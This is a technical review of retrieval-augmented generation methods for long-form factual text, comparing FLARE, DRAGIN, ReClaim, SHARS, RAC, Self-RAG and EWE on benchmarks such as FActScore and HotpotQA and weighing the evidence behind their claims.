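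Letting the model write its own search commands scored lower, at 42.4. Searching with sub-questions did better, at 47.8, but required hand-written examples for the task. When writing its own commands, the model issued too few searches, but too many disrupted the answer, so Jiang and colleagues had to adjust the probability of the bracket that opens a command. Spataru and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that could query a search-based system at any point.

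Searching more often didn't always help. On two-step questions, accuracy stopped improving once FLARE searched for more than about 60% of sentences. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell when it searched for more than 50%, and even a single retrieval gave worse results than none. Jiang and colleagues conclude that searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually works well. Unneeded passages can evidently distract the model from an answer it would have got right.

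### DRAGIN's trigger and query

*Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, groups FLARE with DRAGIN as dynamic retrieval, in which a model's needs during writing determine the searches. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, changed both the trigger and the query. Their trigger gives each token tᵢ a score:

S(tᵢ) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's prediction at the position of token tᵢ. aᵢ is the largest attention weight from any later token to tᵢ, so it estimates how much the rest of the text depends on tᵢ. sᵢ is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all others. The system searches when a score exceeds a threshold.

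Suppose two words both have an entropy of 1.5. One is the name of a university, which a later word attends to with a weight of 0.6, and the other is a decorative adjective with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying entropy by weight gives scores of 0.90 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.6 triggers a search for the name only. FLARE might have searched for either. Because the attention weight aᵢ depends on later tokens, DRAGIN has to generate text beyond an uncertain word before it can determine whether to go back.

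DRAGIN builds the query from the earlier words that received the most attention when the model produced the doubtful word, keeping them in their original order. These words can come from anywhere in the text so far, so the query can include a subject that the model named several sentences ago. The query excludes the doubtful word, so a wrong university can't enter the query at this point. DRAGIN then cuts the text just before the doubtful word and continues from there with the new passages, whereas FLARE rewrites the whole sentence.

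Su and colleagues tested this on four sets of short-answer questions with three chat models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. DRAGIN beat single retrieval in 10 of the 12 combinations. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 26.3% to 31.4%. Their version of FLARE scored lower than single retrieval in 11 of the 12 combinations, including 18.0% on HotpotQA with the same model.

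This result suggests that FLARE's original gains depended on the model. FLARE treats a low probability as a sign of missing knowledge, and these smaller chat models may have had less reliable probabilities than GPT-3.5. With Vicuna, FLARE searched about once per question or less. But too few searches can't fully explain the poor results, because with the larger Llama 2 it searched 5.5 times per question on IIRC, a reading-comprehension set, and still scored below a model with no retrieval.

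Two further experiments test the trigger and the query separately. The first always used the last sentence as the query, and the larger Llama 2 scored 12.8% on IIRC with FLARE's trigger, 17.1% with a search after every sentence and 18.7% with DRAGIN's trigger. The second always used DRAGIN's trigger, and exact match on HotpotQA was 25.5% with the last sentence as the query, 26.2% with FLARE's query and 31.4% with DRAGIN's. DRAGIN's query therefore improved results more than its trigger did, at least when the trigger is compared with searching after every sentence. The retriever mattered about as much as the query. Replacing BM25, a standard method based on matching words, with a neural retriever lowered DRAGIN's score on HotpotQA from 31.4% to 26.4%.

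Later tests cast doubt on whether DRAGIN's trigger detects missing knowledge. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve, all with Llama 3.1 8B. For most of the recent systems, including DRAGIN, the method's signal was little better than chance at predicting which questions the model would get wrong without retrieval. DRAGIN's answers were still among the best, so its success may owe more to good queries and frequent searches than to the timing of those searches. Consistent with this, IRCoT, which has no confidence trigger, was about as accurate as DRAGIN on questions with several steps.

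### Keeping key facts close to the answer

A search can find the right fact but leave it thousands of tokens away from the sentence it should support. In *Micro-Macro Retrieval* (ICLR 2026), Feng, Li and colleagues argue that accuracy rises as key information moves closer to the output, and they designed a system around this claim.

The evidence cited for the claim is weak. It is a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of its input. This shows that position matters, but distance from the output can't be the only factor, because accuracy would then be lowest with the document at the start.

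Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that the expected contribution of a piece of evidence falls steadily with distance. Their argument uses rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order. The match between two tokens depends on the distance Δ between them through a sum of terms in cos(Δθᵢ) and sin(Δθᵢ), where each θᵢ is a fixed frequency. Sines and cosines rise and fall, so the formula alone doesn't imply a steady decline, and Feng and colleagues don't prove one. The summaries that drifted from their source towards the end are more direct evidence that distance can matter.

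The system uses a different kind of retrieval in each of its two phases. In the reasoning phase, it searches Wikipedia as often as it needs, which Feng and colleagues call macro retrieval. It saves each fact it finds that the answer will need under a short label. In the answer phase, it can no longer search Wikipedia and uses micro retrieval instead. Before writing a part of the answer, it looks up the relevant label, and the saved fact appears in the text immediately before the words that use it.

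In one example, a hotel guest asks for the lowest price for a suite after a discount, and the room number. The model finds two available suites, at 200 and 220, and confirms that the guest gets 10% off. It saves the discounted price, 180, and the room number, 301. In the answer phase, it looks up the price and writes the first sentence, then looks up the room and writes the second. This resembles sentence-by-sentence generation from retrieved passages, except that the model looks up its own notes, so the answer will repeat any mistake in them.

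Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multi-step questions. For a correct answer, the reward is

r = s_final + (1/3) s_key + (1/10) s_cons

The three scores measure how well the final answer matches the correct answer, how well the saved facts match the correct answer, and how well the final answer agrees with the saved facts. A wrong answer in the right format gets a reward of 0.1. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The update excludes the passages and looked-up facts because the model didn't write them.

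The model is trained in two stages, first to search and save, then to look facts up while answering. The smaller model reached 13.2% exact match on HotpotQA when trained on everything at once, compared with 38.7% when trained in two stages. Ordinary single retrieval without this training reached 21.0%.

The table shows exact-match scores for the larger model. ReSearch is the most informative comparison because it also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search repeatedly but has no store of facts.

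| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 19.2 | 25.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Single retrieval | 31.9 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT | 30.3 | 21.6 | 7.0 | 24.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| Micro-Macro Retrieval | 44.1 | 48.9 | 24.1 | 44.6 |

ReSearch already achieved most of the improvement over single retrieval. The fact store and the lookups added 0.6 to 2.2 points, except on HotpotQA with the smaller model, where they added nothing. When Feng and colleagues joined three questions into one prompt, Micro-Macro Retrieval led ReSearch by 1.8 to 3.7 points, more than on single questions from the same sets.

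One experiment tested the effect of the lookups alone. When the larger model received all its saved facts at the start of the answer, exact match on MuSiQue fell from 24.1% to 23.4%, or about 18 of 2,417 questions. This is weak evidence for the claim about distance, but the experiment didn't test that claim well. The store holds fewer than 100 tokens on average, so the facts were close to the answer in both versions.

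All the paper's reported tests use questions with short answers, sometimes several at a time, although its subtitle is about reducing hallucination in long-form text. The tests don't measure whether looking up notes before each sentence would make a longer text such as a biography more accurate.

### The cost of searching again

Ram and colleagues explain that every new search adds computation, both to run the search and to process the model's input again. A language model normally stores the intermediate results for text it has already read, so each new token takes little computation. These results depend on everything earlier in the input, so if new passages replace the old ones at the front, the model can't reuse the stored results for any of the text after them.

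Retrieving new passages before every sentence can make the model process about nine times as many tokens as retrieving once. For example, if each retrieval returns 1,000 tokens of passages and the answer has ten sentences of 25 tokens each, the model processes 1,250 tokens with a single retrieval. With retrieval before every sentence, it processes 11,375, because it reads 1,000 tokens of passages ten times and rereads the growing answer each time. The time doesn't grow ninefold, because a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text.

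FLARE skips some searches but generates extra text. It generates 64 tokens at each step and keeps only the first sentence, so it discards more than half of a typical draft even when it accepts the sentence. When it rejects the sentence, the model must rewrite it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted this overhead per question, and the counts are for the two-step questions. Accuracy in their table is the share of outputs that contain the correct answer.

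| Method | Accuracy, one-step questions (Natural Questions) | Accuracy, two-step questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 49.6 | 37.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 45.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 42.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 45.6 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Repeated searching improved accuracy on the two-step questions but took roughly four to six times as many model calls. On the one-step questions, all three systems were less accurate than a single search. DRAGIN ran fewer searches than IRCoT but called the model more often, so counting only searches understates how much computation it needs. With a commercial model, the calls may well cost more than the searches.

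For simple questions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an approach that needs less computation. The system measures the model's uncertainty about its whole answer and searches at most once, so it makes no more than two model calls. It matched or beat the more complex systems on most one-step questions but fell well behind them on 2WikiMultihopQA, where one search is often not enough.

A different architecture can avoid most of the rereading. RETRO processes retrieved passages in a separate encoder, and the main model uses the encoder's output without having the passages in its own input. New passages therefore don't require the model to recompute its stored results for earlier text. Each search of RETRO's two-trillion-token database takes about 10 milliseconds and serves 64 tokens, which Borgeaud and colleagues consider negligible compared with the time needed to generate them. However,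 RETRO needs special training, while FLARE and DRAGIN work with existing models. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar separation to reduce FLARE's computation.

In systems that keep passages in the input, the interval between searches is still a compromise between speed and quality. *FlashBack* (2024), a design for faster retrieval-augmented models, makes this interval adjustable. Micro-Macro Retrieval adds little time to the searches it already makes, because looking up a label in a small store takes almost no time. The method took 4.7 seconds per HotpotQA question, compared with 4.3 for ReSearch.

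## Whether each sentence follows from its passages, and what to do when it does not

Even when a search returns the right passage, the model can write something the passage doesn't support. FLARE, for example, uses new passages to rewrite doubtful sentences but doesn't check whether the passages support the result.

A sentence written from a supplied passage can be both grounded in the passage and true, but the passage guarantees neither. One model was asked when the Brisbane Broncos, a rugby league club, last won a premiership. Its answer, 2006, was true at the time and matched the retrieved Wikipedia passage. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a biography from a list of claims that said Oscar Wilde discovered quantum mechanics. A text that repeats those claims is grounded but false. If a model's passages cover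 only Joe Biden's years in the Senate, a true sentence about his university is ungrounded.

A checker that only compares sentences with their passages would accept the Wilde biography and reject the sentence about Biden.

### How often models stray from their passages

Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, tested four families of open models from 2023: Pythia, Falcon, MPT and Silo. For the ambiguous questions in ASQA, the models received three Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search. For the multi-step questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA, Stolfo directly supplied the documents that contain the answer, so poor retrieval can't explain ungrounded sentences on those two datasets.

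TRUE, a separate model trained to decide whether one text implies another, then checked every sentence against each supplied document and the five most similar passages from the generating model's training data, or from a comparable dataset. A sentence counted as ungrounded only if none of these texts supported it. The test is lenient because a correct fact reproduced from training would often pass even if no supplied document supported it.

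Even so, only about 44% of the sentences that Pythia 12B wrote on ASQA were supported by either source. In answers that contained at least one correct reference answer, nearly half of the sentences were unsupported. For Falcon 180B, the largest model, about 25% of the sentences in such answers were unsupported.

Many ungrounded sentences contain the right names but make a false claim. When asked which bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas, Pythia correctly named the Pacific Ocean and the Gulf of California, but wrote that the gulf connects the Pacific to the Atlantic. Falcon 180B correctly listed Brazil's five World Cup victories, but wrote that Germany had also won five, when it had won four. A score based only on whether the expected names appear would count both answers as correct.

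Larger models generally stayed closer to their sources, but the improvement with size was not steady. The two smallest Pythia models wrote mostly ungrounded sentences, there was no clear trend between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and Falcon improved clearly at 40 and 180 billion. Instruction tuning also helped.

Stolfo compared decoding rules by giving an answer credit only if a minimum share of its sentences was grounded, then raising that minimum. Scores fell quickly under random sampling and also fell under greedy decoding, but barely changed under beam search. One likely reason is that beam search wrote shorter answers and copied proportionately longer stretches of the passages. Randomness alone can't explain the difference, because greedy decoding isn't random.

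Human annotators agreed with TRUE in 82% of cases. Stolfo also checked 50 ungrounded sentences by hand and found false information in 40 of them. Lack of support is therefore a strong sign of false information in these models' output, but deleting every ungrounded sentence would also remove some true ones. TRUE compared each sentence with one document at a time, so it could also reject a sentence that correctly combined information from two.

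### Writing from a clean list of claims

Retrieved passages are long and partly irrelevant, so a model can easily pick up the wrong detail. PIC-Bench, a benchmark of about 1,200 prompts by He and colleagues, removes this difficulty by giving each prompt a list of short claims with no duplicates or contradictions. In six of the eight tasks, the model has to include every claim and add nothing. In the other two, it may leave claims out but still can't add any. VeriScore's extractor splits the finished text into claims, and a language model compares them with the list. Recall can therefore be calculated from the exact number of listed claims instead of a conventional K.

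GPT-4o did best among the existing models. Its average F1 on the first six tasks was 90.5, but only 27.9% of its texts matched their lists perfectly. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 82.5 and 13.1%. A text also fails to match if it omits a claim, so these results don't support He and colleagues' conclusion that leading models hallucinate in more than 70% of these texts. The other two tasks give a better estimate because they count only additions. On those tasks, 32.3% of GPT-4o's texts contained at least one unsupported claim.

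Long lists were much harder to reproduce perfectly. GPT-4o succeeded on 7.7% of the biographies of lesser-known and well-known people in the largest set, which had about 50 claims each. It succeeded on 47.3% of the answers to ELI5 questions, which had about 12. A constant error rate per claim could produce a similar gap. If the model handled each claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would write a perfect text for 7.5% of the long lists (0.95^50.5) and 53% of the short ones (0.95^12.5). Checking errors add up in the same way, so a checker that wrongly failed 2% of correct claims would pass only 36% of the biographies even if all of them were perfect.

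Both models scored lower on the biographies with swapped names, where the evidence conflicted with what they knew. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94.0 when the claims described the named person to 74.6 when they described someone else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1 to 1.0 because it consistently refused to write false biographies. That refusal is useful when the passage is wrong, but relying on memory this way would be a problem when the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date.

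Training can improve grounding considerably. He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on texts that kept to the claims supplied, then on pairs of texts in which only one suited those claims. Its average F1 rose from 69.1 to 91.0. When the claims came from retrieved passages, the share of reference answers it gave on ASQA rose from 52.5% to 61.5%, so better grounding also made its answers there more correct.

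In another of their tests, a 70-billion-parameter model drafted answers to requests such as naming politicians born in a certain city, and checked its own claims. Smaller models then wrote the final answers using only the claims that had passed. The precision of these answers ranged from 53.4% to 86.0%, depending on which smaller model wrote them, so the last step can evidently still introduce unchecked text.

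### Choosing the evidence before the sentence

One remedy is to choose the evidence for a sentence before the model writes it. DKGen uses whole passages as evidence, and Slobodkin and colleagues use spans of text. With Gemini, the chosen spans supported 79.5% of the sentences in summaries and 78.7% of those in answers to questions, so about one sentence in five went beyond the evidence chosen for it.

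Gemini scored 88.7% on summaries and 49.8% on questions when asked to add citations as it wrote. The first figure is higher partly because these citations pointed to whole documents, averaging 844 tokens per sentence compared with 93, and a long document is much more likely to support a sentence than a short span is.

ReClaim makes the model quote its evidence first. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, built it from two copies of Llama 3 8B with different training:

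1. The first copy reads the question, all the passages and the answer so far, and quotes one or more sentences from the passages.
2. The second copy writes the next part of the answer from that quotation and the earlier quotations and claims. It doesn't see the rest of the passages.
3. The two copies alternate until the answer is complete. The claims, without the quotations, form the answer.

A constraint on decoding keeps the quotations exact. The system stores every sentence from the passages in a prefix tree, where sentences with the same opening words share a branch until they differ. While quoting, the model can choose only tokens that continue along a branch, and it has to reach the end of the sentence. When the researchers prompted a model to quote without this constraint, about a quarter of the quoted text did not match its source.

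Citation accuracy is the share of answer sentences that the quotation supports, again according to TRUE. The table compares four ways of using Llama 3 8B.

| Citation accuracy (%) | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations added while writing | 54.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
| ReClaim's format, by prompting only | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| ReClaim, one trained model | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| ReClaim, two trained models | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

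The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of narrowing the evidence. Both versions alternate quotations with claims and learn from the same data, but the single model's input includes all the passages when it writes each claim. Hiding the passages probably accounts for much of the difference of 20 points or more, but perhaps not all of it, because the training methods also differed. TRUE also filtered the training data, so the models may have learned to write sentences that this checker accepts.

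ReClaim didn't improve on the simplest method in answer correctness, which is measured separately. For ASQA, correctness is the share of reference answers that appear in the text, and for the other two datasets it is the share of key claims that the text covers.

| Answer correctness (%) | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations added while writing | 55.2 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| ReClaim, two trained models | 53.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

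Xia and colleagues report an average loss of only 6% against ChatGPT with ordinary citations, but ReClaim covered about a third fewer key claims on ExpertQA than either ChatGPT or the same base model. They suggest this is because the model can no longer use its memory to fill gaps in the passages.

Citation accuracy can stay high even when correctness falls. The main results for ASQA and ELI5 came from passages chosen because they contained the answers. With ordinary search results, correctness fell from 53.5% to 40.0% on ASQA and from 17.8% to 6.5% on ELI5, while citation accuracy stayed at 91.0% and 89.4%. In another variant, an untrained model summarized each quotation. Citation accuracy rose to between 94.5% and 97.7%, but correctness on ASQA fell to 33.0% and the text became much less fluent.

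ReClaim also writes out its quotations, which often more than doubles the length of the output. It isn't designed for sentences that need evidence from several places.

### Checking a sentence before writing the next

The other main remedy is to check each sentence, and revise it if it fails, before generating the next. EVER, which Kang, Ni and Yao describe in *Ever* (2023), prompts a language model to verify each sentence and rewrites it if the check finds an error. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (2024), EVER targets both claims that contradict the source and claims that the source doesn't support.

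EVER is designed mainly to stop early errors from affecting later sentences, an effect that has been weak in biographies. It can still benefit from correcting each sentence individually. It searches with three kinds of query for every sentence, so a ten-sentence answer takes 30 searches, and it can correct a sentence twice.

Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, ran EVER on the FActScore biographies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote without passages, EVER's corrections raised precision from 78.9% to 93.3%. When the model already had retrieved passages, precision went from 93.4% to 93.7%, which is no real difference. These results support checking individual sentences, but to save time, Li and Flanigan let the model finish the whole text before correcting it. They therefore didn't test whether it helps to correct each sentence before the model writes the next. They also report precision without the number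 of claims, so some of the gain could come from shorter biographies.

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes SHARS, a method that works while the text is being written. SHARS is designed to accept any hallucination detector, including one that searches the web. By default, it uses no outside source and tests whether the model gives consistent answers about its own claims.

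The detector splits a sentence into claims and identifies the person or thing each one concerns. It writes several questions about each claim and samples several answers to each question. It then groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, using the total probability of the answers in each. Because of this grouping, differences in wording don't affect the result as they would with token entropy. For the claim that Biden attended the University of Delaware, if nine of ten equally weighted answers name Delaware and one names Pennsylvania, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the answers split four, three and three among different universities, it is 1.09 nats. The detector averages the entropy over the questions and rejects the claim if the average exceeds a threshold.

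SHARS keeps a sentence if all its claims pass and discards it if none do. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. The system keeps a discarded sentence in the model's context only while the model writes a different one, which discourages it from returning to the same topic. The system ends the answer after discarding several sentences in a row, so it can also decline a request.

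Papernotes, a site that summarizes research papers, gives these results for Qwen3-32B on the FActScore biographies:

| Method | Requests answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| DoLa | 95.6% | 8.2 | 9.3 | 53.1% |
| ChatProtect | 98.9% | 6.8 | 8.1 | 54.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set for information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
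| SHARS, set for precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS retrieves nothing, yet it outperformed three other methods: DoLa, which changes token probabilities by comparing layers of the model; ChatProtect, which checks for contradictions between the model's own sentences; and Self-Endorse, which compares several sampled answers. Texts generated with SHARS contained fewer facts in total than those from greedy decoding but more supported ones, which stopping early could not have achieved. The model could apparently produce further correct facts, but did so only when the system rejected its first choice.

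Declining difficult requests explains part of SHARS's higher precision. Refusals would have the largest effect if every biography SHARS declined would have scored zero under greedy decoding. Leaving those biographies out would then raise greedy decoding's average to 56.1% for the first SHARS setting and 63.3% for the second. Refusals therefore account for at most 4 of the 21 points gained in the first setting and at most 11 of the 26 in the second. If the fact counts leave out declined requests, the more precise setting delivered slightly fewer supported facts per request than greedy decoding, about 9.1 against 9.7.

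In a comparison of SHARS variants, letting the model continue past a rejected sentence gave 69.4% precision, while sampling the same sentence again at a different temperature gave 64.8%. Removing the step that rewrites partly true sentences raised precision from 69.4% to 73.5% but lowered the share of requests answered from 91.8% to 54.4%. SHARS takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding.

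SHARS's default check passes a sentence when the model's answers agree, so a sentence that passes may be neither grounded nor true. If the model names the same wrong university ten times, the entropy is zero and the false claim passes. Huang and colleagues found that most confident errors in instruction-tuned models were stable in this way.

### False alarms and missed errors

A detector can reject a true claim (a false alarm) or accept a false one (a missed error). Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

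False alarms matter more when few of the draft's sentences are false. Suppose a detector catches 60% of false sentences and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If 50 of a draft's 1,000 sentences are false, it rejects 30 false sentences and 95 true ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. Deleting every rejected sentence lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.3% but removes a tenth of the correct text. If 400 of the sentences are false, the same detector rejects 240 false sentences and only 60 true ones.

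*SHAM-Bench* (2026) shows how much a detector's quality depends on the task. It scores detectors on finding sentences that contain errors, using F1, which falls when they raise false alarms or miss errors. LettuceDetect, a small specialized detector, scored 0.84 on answers written from supplied passages but 0.34 on biographies. GPT-5-mini with reasoning and an optimized prompt scored 0.64 on the answers and 0.79 on the biographies. No method exceeded 0.50 on one set of summaries. A detector that works well for checking sentences against retrieved passages can therefore be a poor choice for checking facts the model adds from memory.

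High F1 scores can also be misleading, because F1 depends on how common errors are. On a dataset where 80% of the sentences contain an error, a detector that rejected every sentence would score 0.89.

Detectors that use only the model's own signals are weaker still. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that output probability and entropy didn't reliably beat guessing at separating correct claims from incorrect ones in long answers. SHARS's detector is better but far from accurate. On another set of biographies, the detector rated a false claim as more doubtful than a true one in 72.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Papernotes reports that SHARS still reached 70.1% precision with plain token entropy, so entropy can be useful in some settings. Even a mediocre detector can help a great deal when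 almost half of the facts in the draft are unsupported, as they were here.

### Correcting the finished text

A system can also check the text after it is complete. Li and Flanigan's RAC splits a finished answer into atomic claims and compares them with passages from a single search. If the model wrote without passages, RAC corrects the claims directly. If it had passages, RAC first labels each claim true, false or not mentioned, and corrects only the false ones. It then revises the whole answer in one step.

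This extra check helped only when the draft was already good. Without it, RAC corrected every claim and damaged true ones in drafts written with passages. But in drafts written without passages, the check caused RAC to leave some errors uncorrected. RAC keeps claims that its passages don't mention, because deleting them gave worse results in early tests. It therefore leaves ungrounded sentences in the text, though it reduces contradictions with the evidence.

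The table gives precision on the FActScore biographies and the time taken, relative to writing once from retrieved passages. RARR and CRITIC are earlier methods that also correct finished answers with search results, and EVER again corrects its sentences at the end.

| Method | GPT-3.5, no passages | GPT-3.5, with passages | GPT-4o, no passages | GPT-4o, with passages | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
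| No correction | 78.9 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 1 |
| RARR | 79.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 70 |
| CRITIC | 85.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 8.1 |
| EVER | 93.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 98 |
| RAC | 88.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 3.9 |

For GPT-3.5, a single retrieval before writing helped as much as the best correction afterwards. The pattern is clearer in smaller models. Llama 3 8B went from 51.1% to 82.6% when RAC corrected biographies it had written without passages, but it reached 91.0% by writing from passages, and RAC then added 1.1 points. The main exception is GPT-4o with passages, where EVER's checking, which requires much more computation, still added almost four points.

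Corrections can also make text less accurate. On 100 LongFact prompts, RAC barely changed GPT-4o's precision with passages, from 82.9% to 83.0%, while RARR lowered it to 77.2% and CRITIC to 50.8%. CRITIC's drop is large even given the wide margins of error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, EVER lowered GPT-3.5's score with passages from 67.2% to 55.7%. Li and Flanigan attribute such losses to new errors introduced by the corrections.

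Deleting a bad claim is safer than rewriting it but removes more content. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that allowing rewrites left more hallucinations than deletion alone. In one case, deleting a claim with an unsupported date also removed a supported detail that a rewrite kept. Another repair replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, which is grounded but no longer makes the original point.

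The size of the benefit also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. After rewriting, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated fell by 28 percentage points with a Qwen model as judge, 21 with Llama and only 1.5 with Gemma.

None of these experiments compares correction during writing with correction afterwards while keeping the detector and the evidence the same. Correcting at the end takes far fewer steps, and in biographies, letting errors spread to later sentences until then probably does little harm. But RAC, which corrects at the end, can only repair the claims already in the text, whereas when SHARS rejects a sentence during writing, the model can replace it with a different fact. Without outside evidence, that fact has to come from the model's memory, which is why Chen and colleagues' system, EWE, combines checking during writing with new retrieval.

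## Comparisons with retrieving once on long-form factuality benchmarks

A sentence-by-sentence system should be compared with the same model writing its whole answer from a single retrieval. Both should use the same sources and write answers of similar length, because better sources or shorter answers can raise a score regardless of the generation method. Comparing the system with a model that retrieves nothing mainly measures the benefit of having passages at all, which is large. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that retrieving once raised the FActScore of biographies by Llama 2 7B from 44.5% to 78.0%. Their system, which works sentence by sentence, reached 81.2%.

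### Self-RAG and a controlled rerun

Self-RAG is trained to write critique tokens, special tokens that rate the passages and the model's own sentences. Before each sentence, the model predicts whether it needs to retrieve. If so, it writes one candidate sentence from each retrieved passage. It then judges whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is. A candidate's score is the probability of the sentence plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the best ratings. The model continues from the two highest-scoring candidates.

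The closest control is a Llama 2 7B model trained on the same 150,000 questions and answers but without the critique tokens or passages. With single retrieval, it scored 78.2%, 3.0 points below Self-RAG. Asai and colleagues note that the 7B Self-RAG often wrote shorter answers, which tends to raise precision. Self-RAG may also have learned to use passages better because its training examples contained them, whether or not it generated text sentence by sentence. A version trained with passages but without critique tokens would have tested this, but Asai and colleagues tried that version only on other tasks.

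The lead disappeared in a later comparison. In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on the FActScore biographies with the same search model and 2018 copy of Wikipedia, five passages per search and a 300-token limit. They fine-tuned the two Llama models on Self-RAG's training data, leaving out the critique tokens for every method except Self-RAG. GPT-3.5 couldn't learn the critique tokens, so it has no Self-RAG score.

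| FActScore (%) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.1 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| Single retrieval | 83.7 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| FLARE | 82.7 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Self-RAG, always retrieving | 70.6 | 84.0 | – |

FLARE scored about a point below single retrieval with all three models. This agrees with its small gains on open-ended tasks in the original experiments. Self-RAG was 13 points below single retrieval with the smaller Llama and about level with the larger one.

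The comparison between FLARE and single retrieval is better controlled than the one with Self-RAG, because the prompts for FLARE and single retrieval both included an instruction to answer succinctly and Self-RAG's didn't. The missing instruction may have made Self-RAG's biographies longer and less precise. It could also explain why Self-RAG did better on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions where answers that cover more score higher. With the larger Llama, Self-RAG's answers contained 46.0% of the reference answers, compared with 27.6% for single retrieval.

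The 300-token limit also makes this a poor test of long text, where new passages should help most.

### How EWE works

EWE, the system that Chen and colleagues built at Meta, combines fresh retrieval with fact-checking during writing. Its name stands for "explicit working memory". It works as follows:

1. Search with the user's request and store the passages in memory.
2. Write until a new sentence is complete.
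3. Search again, using the request and the new sentence as the query. Add the passages that score above a threshold to memory, and drop the oldest ones.
4. At set intervals, split the new sentence into claims, search Google for each one and judge whether the results support it.
5. If a claim fails, add the evidence to memory, delete the sentence and write it again.
6. Continue with the next sentence until the answer is complete.

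In one example from the EWE paper, a model writes that the bird of paradise plant prefers dry air. The checker finds that the plant thrives in 60% to 70% humidity. EWE adds this evidence to its memory, goes back to the end of the previous sentence and writes a corrected sentence.

The memory consists of several units, which hold the intermediate results the model computes when it reads a passage, not the passage's text. The model processes the units in parallel. In each layer, it combines every unit separately with the prompt and the answer so far, which gives an output hᵢ for each unit. It then takes a weighted average:

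h = Σ αᵢhᵢ / Σ αᵢ

The weight αᵢ comes from the attention computation and is larger when the unit matches the model's attention query more closely. If three units have weights of 6, 3 and 1, they contribute 60%, 30% and 10% of the result. The full sum has one more term, for the prompt and answer without any memory unit, because Chen and colleagues found that it made long answers more fluent.

EWE encodes only the new passage and reuses its stored results for the other units and the text already written, which avoids most of the reprocessing that makes fresh retrieval slow. Chen and colleagues say EWE isn't significantly slower than FLARE or DRAGIN, but they give no timings.

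### EWE against single retrieval

Chen and colleagues tested EWE with Llama 3.1 on four sets of prompts: 250 from LongFact, 141 from FAVA, 181 biographies, and 241 fact-seeking requests from real users, called AlpacaFact. They asked for as many specific details as possible in every answer. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter model are VeriScore F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Method | LongFact | FAVA | AlpacaFact | Biography |
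|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Single retrieval | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| DRAGIN | 71.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 42.8 |
| EWE | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

EWE beat single retrieval by 3.2, 4.2, 0.9 and 5.9 points. It beat no retrieval by 11.6, 9.0, 3.1 and 12.6 points, margins about three times as large on average.

DRAGIN, which searches again when the model seems uncertain about an important word, was slightly worse than single retrieval on three of the four sets. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was worse on all four, scoring 34.7 on biographies against 41.4 for single retrieval. Chen and colleagues suggest that DRAGIN's way of writing queries doesn't suit long answers and so finds less useful passages. These results and FLARE's suggest that searching more often isn't enough to make a long answer more factual.

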